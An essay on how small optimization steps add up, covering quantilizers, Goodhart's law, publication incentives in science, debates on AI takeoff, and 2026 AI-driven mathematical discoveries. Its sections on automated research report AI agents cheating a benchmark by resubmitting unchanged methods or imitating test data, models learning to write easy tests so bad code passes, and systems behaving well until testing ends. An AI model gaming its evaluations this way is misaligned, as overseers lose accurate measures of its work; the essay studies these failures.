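Yudkowsky warns that people remember whoever reached a theory first, who will often be someone who needed unusually little evidence. Others might have arrived later by smaller steps, so the discoverer's leap can be much larger than the discovery required. Lists of multiples have the opposite bias, because they favour easy steps. Yudkowsky also guesses that one-in-a-million intelligence, or about 20 bits, is enough to make someone a potential Einstein, which would mean at least 6,000 of them alive at once.

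In a companion essay, *Faster Than Science* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that finding a hypothesis worth testing is much more work than testing it, especially outside routine science. Among the roughly 4 billion equations that 32 bits can specify, giving one a 10% chance of being right takes about 29 bits of evidence, and raising that chance to 90% takes only about 6 more.

The 29 bits don't all have to come from one person, so they don't necessarily imply a great leap. One reader of the essay replied that earlier theories, instruments and observations narrow the options before anybody starts guessing. Einstein, for example, inherited Maxwell's equations and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. Nobody has found a way to divide the 29 bits between what a discoverer inherits and what they add.

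Yudkowsky also calls academic science "a highly inefficient processor of evidence", because researchers need extra proof to overcome prejudice and entrenched opposition. The blog Planned Obsolescence similarly compares science to a court that throws out rumours even when they are informative. But when work proceeds in stages, strict rules help because fewer wrong results are accepted, so the next researcher can build on a result without repeating it. A community that accepted weaker evidence would pass each stage sooner but would more often find, ten stages later, that an early one was wrong.

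### Ten small steps still make thirty bits

The clicking lock takes only 80 attempts to open, but its combination is still one in a billion. Each of the ten steps is modest relative to what the burglar knew just before it, but together they are extreme relative to the start. Similarly, each round of practice changed DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero only slightly. Yet in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky points out that it passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The final program was unremarkable relative to its version of an hour earlier, but extremely rare relative to the random play it started from.

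A claim that a process uses only weak optimization therefore means little without a stated starting point for the measurement. For safety, the most useful starting point is the range of options on which people have checked that the proxy tracks what they want. Suppose developers improve a plan over ten rounds, each time keeping a version that scores in the top eighth. If they checked the score only against ordinary plans at the start, the final plan is 30 bits beyond anything they checked. If they check it again after every round, by a method that doesn't rely on the score, each new plan is only 3 bits beyond the last one they checked. Small steps are safer mainly because they give people more chances to check, and the advantage disappears if nobody does.

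Even careful checking may miss failures that appear late. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the mildest, a basketball coach picks players by height and they play worse than he expected. In the second, raising the measure does nothing for the goal, as when a player puts on thicker soles. The third involves extreme options, and the fourth involves adversaries who manipulate the measure. Because an adversary has good reason to behave well until the testing is over, nine successful rounds are only limited evidence about the tenth.

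Some results are also dangerous only in combination. Physicists took many steps between Roentgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 and the first atomic bomb in 1945. Before the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938, hardly any of those steps would have alarmed a reader who knew the previous one.

### Harm in one step and harm across ten

Taylor's quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, make it possible to put numbers on this. The bound on harm is

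expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

This limit holds for any kind of harm, foreseen or not. If the base distribution is ordinary human behaviour and *q* is 0.1, the expected harm from one decision by the system is at most ten times that from one decision by a person. For a project with many decisions, the limit depends on how the harm comes about.

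Suppose a system makes ten decisions in a row at *q* = 0.1, and each decision can cause a separate accident. If ordinary decisions cause an accident one time in 100,000, ten of them cause about one accident in every 10,000 projects. Ten quantilized decisions cause at most one in every 1,000, which is still no more than ten times as many.

Now suppose the harm depends on the whole sequence, as with a combination lock that releases something dangerous. The lock has ten dials with ten positions each, so turning them at random opens it once in ten billion tries on average. The system makes no single position more than ten times as likely as before, but if the combination is the top-scoring position on every dial, the system opens the lock every time. The whole sequence can become up to (1/*q*)¹⁰, or 10¹⁰, times as likely.

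This is a worst case. If the score is unrelated to the danger, the combination the system picks is no more likely to be dangerous than any other. The factor approaches 10¹⁰ only when the score favours the dangerous choice at nearly every step. That could happen unintentionally, for example if each step scores a little better when the system gains money, access or computing power.

A designer can restore the stricter limit by treating the ten-step plan as one decision and choosing at random from the top tenth of whole plans. Every kind of harm then grows by at most a factor of ten. However, the plan gets only 3.3 bits of selection, instead of the 33 bits from ten separate choices.

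Quantilizing does not avoid this trade-off, because the same number limits both the benefit and the harm. On the first lock, ten steps at *q* = 1/8 can make a one-in-a-billion outcome nearly certain, whether it is a success or a disaster. Working in stages reduces the number of attempts from a billion to 80 but does not change that limit.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* works out the mathematics of quantilization for systems that make a sequence of decisions, and shows that computing a quantilizing policy is not fundamentally harder than computing an ordinary optimal one. However, the version of quantilization it generalizes assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the harm from the others. That assumption suits separate accidents but excludes the dangerous lock.

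### How selecting for publications can degrade science

Science itself may be an example of small selections adding up to a failure. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a community of 100 laboratories whose success depends on how much they publish. Each laboratory tests new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and can publish only positive results. Each also has a level of effort that it puts into avoiding false positives, and more effort makes its work more reliable but slower.

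At the starting level of effort, a laboratory begins a study in about 63% of time steps. It detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. With a fifth of that effort, it begins a study in about 77% of time steps and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones.

After each time step, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of ten randomly drawn laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Picking the best of ten takes about 3.3 bits, the same as one quantilized step at *q* = 0.1. No laboratory in the simulation cheats or decides to lower its standards.

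Effort nonetheless fell, and the rate of false discoveries rose. By the model's formulas, about 36% of published findings are false at the starting level of effort. At the lowest level, a laboratory wrongly confirms 67% of false hypotheses, and about 88% of its published findings are false. It publishes nearly nine times as much as a laboratory at the starting level, including about 60% more true findings, but a reader has no way to tell which findings are true. Each new laboratory differed only slightly from its parent, so nobody comparing one generation with the last would have noticed much wrong.

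The simulation is better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed, because it ran for a million time steps, or roughly 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, far more than real science has had. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and power did not improve over the period, despite repeated and widely cited appeals to increase it. This fits the idea that incentives prevent improvement, but it is weaker evidence that methods are getting worse, since power didn't fall either.

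Replication, which many scientists would say corrects errors, slowed the decline of effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model but did not prevent it. Effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications. The conditions were generous, since journals accepted every replication and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Replication did hurt the average careless laboratory, but some were lucky enough to avoid exposure. These had the best records of all, so their methods spread.

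Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that the first author rewrote the simulation from its published description without looking at the original code. Most results matched, but one differed because an error in the original program had kept laboratories from acting on their own tendency to replicate. With the error fixed, replication was rewarded so heavily that nearly every study was a replication after about 730,000 time steps. Careless replications were rewarded too, so effort kept falling until careless new findings brought greater rewards and replication declined. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, and both teams agree that the original conclusion stands.

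The episode gives defenders of replication some support, since the check caught an error that had gone unnoticed for about six years. But a scientist who checks a famous paper out of curiosity is outside the reward system the model describes. In the simulation, replication only adjusted a laboratory's score, and the laboratory with the highest score still won.

Changing what the system selects for seems to work better. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, modelled funders choosing at random among proposals that meet a standard of rigour. This reduced false discoveries, particularly when combined with better peer review and more publication of negative results. The lottery helps because it stops rewarding laboratories for scoring at the very top of a flawed measure. The reasoning behind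 quantilizers is similar.

### What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano dispute

People who disagree about the danger of advanced AI often disagree about how much small steps can achieve. Yudkowsky thinks the most important tasks need a powerful system. In *AGI Ruin*, he uses the term "pivotal act" for what an AI would have to do to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. People often suggest using AI only for a narrow, safe purpose. Yudkowsky replies that the purpose usually either "takes very powerful cognition that is not passively safe" or wouldn't stop a less careful developer six months later. He argues that if a weak system could perform a pivotal act, people could probably do it already.

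He also doubts that developers could train a system for such a task in safe stages. A system can practise a simple task millions of times, but nobody could let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology. It would have to apply what it learned on easier tasks to a much harder one, and the developers would have to trust that its good behaviour carried over too, because they might not get a second chance if it didn't.

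This view is compatible with a history of science made up of modest steps. Yudkowsky accepts that people solve "pretty difficult things over time, when they get lots of tries", and thinks they could probably solve AI alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. But he claims that the dangerous stage gives no feedback and allows only one attempt. He also gives an example of a simple step that was hard to find. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function to pass signals between layers. A much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works better, but researchers took decades to discover, test and popularize it.

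The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, drew the opposite lesson from the history of innovation. He argued that most progress comes from many small gains spread across many people and firms, and that large insights account for only a modest share. On this view, powerful AI would need a huge stock of tools and knowledge, which competing teams would build gradually and copy or buy from one another. One team would therefore be unlikely to leap far ahead of the rest.

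Hanson's account fits the patent record fairly well, because most patents since the late nineteenth century have combined existing parts. But a technology could owe 95% of its value to small gains and still have needed one 20-bit step, so a step's share of total progress is a poor measure of whether it was necessary. For example, thousands of small improvements may account for most of the value of modern communications, but many of them would have been pointless without Shannon's proof or something like it.

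Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that before anyone builds a very powerful version of a technology, someone has usually built a slightly weaker version that was already useful. He therefore expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive. In a 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, he argued that early transformative systems will probably learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first alongside many people. He thought Yudkowsky's point about nanotechnology ignored systems of this kind. Christiano expects designers to find or create enough signs of partial progress to guide the work.

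Christiano has also proposed a way to build a strong system in stages. Many copies of a weaker, trusted system work together on a problem, a successor learns to imitate what the group can do, and the process repeats. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected that he could find no concrete setup in which all the parts worked at the same time. Christiano accepted these difficulties as legitimate and largely agreed with how Yudkowsky described them. Proving that each copy is safe would not be enough to show that the group is safe, because the group might do something harmful that no single copy would do.

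In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the record of AI progress and discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky suggested that the result, if true, refuted Christiano's view. Christiano expects steady progress mainly where many people are already working hard to improve a measure, so Yudkowsky stressed that DeepMind had put a lot of effort into the area. A few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had posted another result as slight evidence for Christiano. Single results like these can't settle much, since both men expect some surprises. Both may also be partly right. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes steady, predictable improvement until systems can do research on their own, followed by a jump.

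Neither Hanson nor Christiano needs to claim that the small steps add up to something weak. If they are right, people will see many intermediate systems and have time to correct mistakes. But the system at the end of the series could still be as extreme as the one Yudkowsky fears.

### Where automated research gets its feedback

Developers now use AI systems to do AI research, so some of these questions have become practical. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limiting the amount of optimization, citing Taylor's work, but rejects the idea because the safety benefit would not justify weakening everything the system does, including the planning that makes it useful. MIRI conceded essentially the same drawback in 2015, when it announced the quantilizer.

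According to the report, limiting how far ahead a system optimizes is more promising. It cites work in which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues rewarded a language model for each step according to whether an overseer approved of it, and never for what happened several steps later. One of their tasks had two steps, writing tests for a program and then writing the program. A model rewarded for the final outcome can learn to write easy tests so that bad code will pass. When the reward for each step depends only on approval of that step, the model gains nothing later from easy tests, so training doesn't encourage them. This method addresses harm that depends on a whole sequence of steps more directly than a quantilizer does, because it removes the pressure to coordinate them. But it relies on the overseer to recognize a good step, and a series of steps that each look good can still lead to a bad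 outcome.

AI developers can usually measure whether a change made a model more capable, but the measurement may be expensive. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefits of some improvements in training methods grow with the amount of computing power, so a change that looks modest in a small experiment can be transformative in a large one. Only a researcher who can afford a large training run would see how much such a change helps, and 80 attempts may be too many if each needs one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that even if automated research suddenly made algorithms much better, very large advances might not follow until developers had accumulated the computing power to exploit the better algorithms.

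In alignment research, the best evidence that small steps work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known problems in smaller models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train a model with it for about 30 minutes, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings.

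The agents made progress on all ten problems. Each problem's top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tested around 150 methods and saw a score each time. The agents' lead may reflect the value of feedback as much as their ability, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

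Picking the best of 150 methods applies about 7 bits of optimization, and even that caused some of the problems that Goodhart's law predicts. The winning scores were somewhat too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly lucky. When agents optimized against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. The researchers also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark. The researchers used several benchmarks, kept another hidden and monitored the code. These precautions seem to have kept the scores close to what they were meant to measure at 7 bits, but it isn't known whether they would at 30.

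Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people already know how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider problems that people don't know how to measure. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next, slightly more capable one is safe. Nobody can safely test whether a very powerful system would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If developers train AI researchers to produce work that human reviewers approve, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers tend to miss.

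They compare this with physics, where many nineteenth-century scientists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Further experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake, and the delay did little damage. But a false belief that a powerful AI is safe could lead its developers to deploy it before anyone finds the error. The history of science is therefore a poor guide here even if every great discovery did come by small steps, because scientists could usually get some of those steps wrong without serious harm.

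More evidence may not help much either. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and undermines them all, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs that do research to make this problem worse, since copies of one system share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

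The plan is structured like the lock, with each generation as a dial. If each safety assessment were 95% reliable and their errors were independent, ten in a row would all be correct about 60% of the time. Developers who have deployed a dangerous system may not be able to start again, as the burglar could after a false click.

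## When AI systems make the same discovery

On 23 November 2026 two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each released a proof of the same conjecture in theoretical computer science, less than four hours apart. The conjecture had gone unproved for 47 years. In both cases an unreleased model had found the proof. Both companies also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

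This looks like a classic multiple discovery, like Newton and Leibniz's discovery of calculus, but made by machines. Because it is recent, there are partial records of some details that are usually missing, such as who knew what and how many attempts failed.

### The determinant and the permanent

The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both involve multiplying together one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible choice. The determinant is calculated by adding half of the same products and subtracting the other half. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the products are 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, so the permanent is 10 and the determinant is −2.

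The minus signs make the determinant far less work to compute than the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) gives figures for a table with 30 rows and 30 columns, where the number of products has 33 digits. Shortcuts reduce the determinant to roughly 810,000 steps. A well-known formula for the permanent still takes about 970 billion steps, and the work keeps doubling as the table grows.

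In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small algebraic circuit can compute the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the terms in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, adds and multiplies them, and can reuse any intermediate result. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas whose circuits grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size. VNP contains formulas that add up a VP formula over exponentially many cases. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so if it had small circuits, everything else in VNP would too. Showing that the permanent needs large circuits is enough to separate the two classes.

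Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table must have a size of at least

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker. Since any fixed power *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* log *n*) with logarithms to base 2, both bounds eventually overtake it, whatever *k* is. They remain far below the 2ⁿ or so steps of the best known method. But the best earlier bound for the permanent was only about *n*² log *n*, according to a Chinese news account, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). That is barely more than the *n*² numbers in the table, and nobody had improved on it for over forty years.

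### An old last step

The day after the releases, Aaronson (2026) wrote tentatively in a blog post, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that his first impression was that the two proofs use similar techniques. Both use what Aaronson calls a "highly nontrivial" compression and finish with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book".

Georg Cantor made diagonalization famous in 1891. Given any list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, the method builds a new sequence by changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place. Complexity theorists use the same idea to construct a problem that every circuit of a certain size gets wrong on at least one input. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a tool by Volker Strassen to split the question into two cases,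 and diagonalization handles one of them.

Tom Gur's verdict sounds quite different. The Cambridge researcher judged that the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to a *New Scientist* article relayed in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

Both judgements can be right. Every specialist knew about diagonalization, but nobody had found a way to put this problem into a form where it would work. If so, most of the difficulty was in the compression that came before. A historian who judged the discovery by its last step would conclude that it was easy, much as Huxley did when he first understood natural selection.

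By Merton's standard, two discoveries are the same if they do the same job for later science. The proofs are therefore one discovery, since either settles Valiant's conjecture. They are different discoveries if described more narrowly, because only Anthropic has the 4/3 bound, while OpenAI's paper extends its own bound to circuits that approximate the permanent arbitrarily closely. 张 also reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

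Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the best-known human plan of attack. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started the programme in 2001 to tackle this difference between the permanent and the determinant. As 新智元 notes, later work had shown that the tool they originally hoped to use could not produce a bound of the required size. The shared omission may reflect this published failure rather than a similarity in how the systems reason.

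### What the release times show

新智元 puts the gap between the releases at 3 hours and 47 minutes, but that gap is very weak evidence of when either system found its result. OpenAI says it had its result on 6 November, 17 days earlier, though it offered no evidence for the date and left mathematicians to decide who was first. Neither company has said how long its system worked on the problem.

OpenAI almost certainly started work before seeing Anthropic's paper. Its Lean proof runs to about 440,000 lines, and in September one of its models took 17 hours just to put a different finished proof into Lean. The gap was probably short because OpenAI already had a result and published it quickly once a rival had gone first, much as Merton's scientists did.

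The two systems were still far from isolated. Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred earlier works, the oldest from 1918, and one of the newest is a manuscript by OpenAI. Both systems could draw on the same published mathematics, and the companies had spent the autumn reading each other's results. So the proofs are probably independent in the sense that neither system copied the other, but they aren't two separate trials.

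The evidence can be much weaker, as a case from October shows. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic released its own paper later, and two human researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, then posted simpler proofs.

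Many researchers had built on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. After OpenAI announced that it was false, anyone else working on it knew to look for a disproof, just as Galileo knew a telescope could be built once he heard that one existed. Unless Anthropic shows that it had its proof before the announcement, this case is better evidence of how hard the problem is for someone who knows the answer than of independent discovery.

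Other results that look like a contest between laboratories are successive improvements, not multiple discoveries. The standard school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables takes about *n*³ steps. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to a record 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI superseded that result in October by lowering it to 2.25.

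### Two teams with one model

The clearest example of people working independently involves two small academic teams. In July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard a talk that raised an open question about unclonable encryption. This branch of quantum cryptography aims to encrypt a message so that a thief cannot split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is revealed. The question was whether an efficient scheme could do this securely without unproven assumptions.

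Ragavan put the question to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, and redirected it every two hours. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, ran the same model inside a system built at UCLA that proposes and criticizes solutions. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper on 23 July, and Ragavan submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* says that neither team knew of the other. A student of Ananth's who was also a friend of Ragavan's noticed the overlap.

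The people worked independently here, but the discoverer was arguably the same both times, since both papers credit the model with the central idea. Asking one model twice is more like asking one mathematician on two days than asking two mathematicians. The second success shows that the first was not a fluke for this model, but it is almost no evidence about whether other minds would have found the idea. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. We also don't know how many others in the audience gave the question to a model and got nothing.

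As more researchers use the same few models, multiple discoveries of this kind should become common. Ananth told Scientific American, in *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, that he had been preparing himself for such an overlap because "everybody has access to it". Anyone who counted these as separate discoveries in a list like Ogburn and Thomas's would greatly overstate how many different routes led to them.

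The case also resembles cryptomnesia, Merton's term for mistaking a forgotten memory for a new idea. Just before posting, Ananth realized that he had seen the model's proposed scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, so the new part was the proof that it was secure enough. The model may have absorbed the scheme from its training data or worked it out independently, and asking it would not reliably show which. The same issue arose when the model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

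### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Independence matters most in the argument over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smoothly flowing fluid can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. The official problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

Most researchers had studied the question with computer simulations. In a 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach, developed with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They built a flow from infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own, so that the whole stack blows up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, stacking the layers made the outside force rough, and nobody could keep it smooth.

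Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked for almost a year with AI models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. By 22 August 2026 they had a computer-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but not the full Navier–Stokes result. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all the ones still open. About 88 hours later, on 5 September, its agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster published his and Alpöge's results late on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own the next day.

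Buckmaster complains that OpenAI took up the problem only after word of his work had spread, and then used the same unusual approach. He and Alpöge had typed all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster says he asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer.

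OpenAI denies having had access to the pair's work. Its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had not used their prompts or proofs to direct its agents, and that its model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method. He accepted that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI later said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility, according to eNCA's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* (2026). It also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

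Outsiders can't settle this from the public record, but much of it doesn't matter here. Even on OpenAI's account, it started work on the problem because of a rumour that someone had solved it. The rumour was wrong, but OpenAI still learned from it where a large effort might succeed. Even on Buckmaster's account, both sides based their approach on work that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. The shared method is therefore weak evidence both that one side copied the other and that the method was the natural one to find.

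The episode also contains fewer multiple discoveries than the headlines suggested. The Euler result was one, and OpenAI concedes priority on it. In September only OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes result. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup with no outside force. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) includes their result in a review of the year. Their theorem is stronger and also covers the case OpenAI had solved, because zero force counts as a smooth force. Navier–Stokes is therefore a multiple if the discovery is that the fluid can blow up, but not if it is that the fluid can blow up without an outside force.

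Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Their layered construction played the same role here as Jones's polynomial did for the knot invariants. The pair found a new tool by an unexpected route, and several groups then took the next step at nearly the same time.

### How large the steps were

These results took very different amounts of computation. For the cycle double cover conjecture, 64 agents worked for just under an hour. OpenAI's Euler proof took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 10,000 agents and 88 hours, or at most 880,000 agent-hours, nearly 14,000 times as many as the cycle double cover conjecture. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, roughly 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results.

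If the agents had made 880,000 separate hour-long attempts and kept the best, they would have applied about 20 bits of selection. But they sent each other almost five million messages across all the problems they tried, so later attempts could build on earlier ones. Like the search for the combination of a lock whose dials click, such a search can find a result far rarer than one in 880,000. It would be odd to call the search weak in either case.

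Historical cases of multiple discovery rarely include a count of failures, but one can be estimated for OpenAI's system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,700. If another company's system tried the same problems with an independent 10% chance of solving each, it would repeat only about 37 of the 372 results. The real overlap would be larger because some problems are easier than others. Still, the famous double proofs are not a reason to expect a rival behind every result, because companies concentrate on famous problems, just as protein laboratories concentrate on popular proteins.

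Two systems succeeded within weeks of each other after 47 years in which nobody had, which suggests that Valiant's conjecture had come within reach of systems at that level. This fits Timothy Gowers's point that the chance of a proof can jump when a new tool arrives, and here the new tool seems to have been the systems themselves. Diagonalization and Strassen's methods had been available for decades, so most of the necessary earlier work seems to have existed long before anyone could use it. That is a problem for the second step of the argument, that a discovery comes within reach of several people once the earlier work exists. But some of the hundred or more works that Anthropic cites are recent, and one of them may have supplied something essential.

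A rough calculation shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose that 200 specialists each gave a tenth of their time to the conjecture for 47 years. That is 940 years of work without a success, so the chance of success per year of work is below about 1 in 300, with 95% confidence. The proof was therefore worth at least 8 bits, and possibly far more, relative to a year of a specialist's work. If five AI companies tried and two succeeded, it was worth 1.3 bits relative to leading AI systems. The inputs are guesses, but no plausible inputs would make the two answers agree.

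The lower figure is weak evidence of safety. A quantilizer that used the work of such systems as its base distribution would need very little extra selection to find the proof, but a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. The case for using human work as the base is that people have long experience of what ordinary human work does, and nobody has that experience with the output of 10,000 agents.

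Some AI results look like modest steps. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known answer in 23 cases and matched it in another 36. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports Gómez-Serrano's view that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. This is perhaps the best evidence from AI for the third step of the argument, that the discoverers need not be extreme. The system stood out for the number of areas it covered, as Kelvin did for the number of discoveries he made.

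A short proof can still be a large step. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, which rules out a possible irregularity in how prime numbers are distributed. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), Bryce Kerr soon cut the proof to six pages and Ben Green to five, and Abhishek Saha asked why mathematicians had missed a five-page argument for decades. An expert can read five pages in an afternoon, but finding the proof means picking it out from all the other arguments of that length, nearly all of which lead nowhere.

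### Work that a computer can check

All the AI proofs in Lean had an advantage that most important work lacks. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so its acceptance is about as good a proxy for correctness as there can be. A system can keep searching for a proof, because a failed attempt uses only computing time. In the lock example, one false click in twenty was enough to ruin most sequences of ten dials. Lean almost never accepts a false step, so an argument of several hundred thousand lines can still be sound.

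People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove, and Lean checks only correctness. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and apologized for publishing one paper that he described as AI slop. The proof was correct, but searching hard for a proof that would pass a correctness test had done nothing to make it readable. O'Donnell and Kintali's simpler versions of the 3-SAT result were an attempt to fix the same kind of problem by hand.

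Being able to check a solution reliably doesn't guarantee finding one. More than 90% of the problems on OpenAI's list stayed unsolved, although a correct solution to any of them could in principle be checked. P versus NP, the better-known Boolean relative of Valiant's conjecture, also remains open, and Fortnow thinks none of the techniques in the new proofs is strong enough to settle it.

For open-ended work, the difficulty comes earlier. There is no equivalent of Lean for deciding which question is worth years of effort, or whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a large one. Human approval is a poor substitute, for the reasons Bowkis and colleagues give. The most important question for AI safety is of this type, because nobody knows how to write "this system will not cause a catastrophe" as a theorem for a computer to check.
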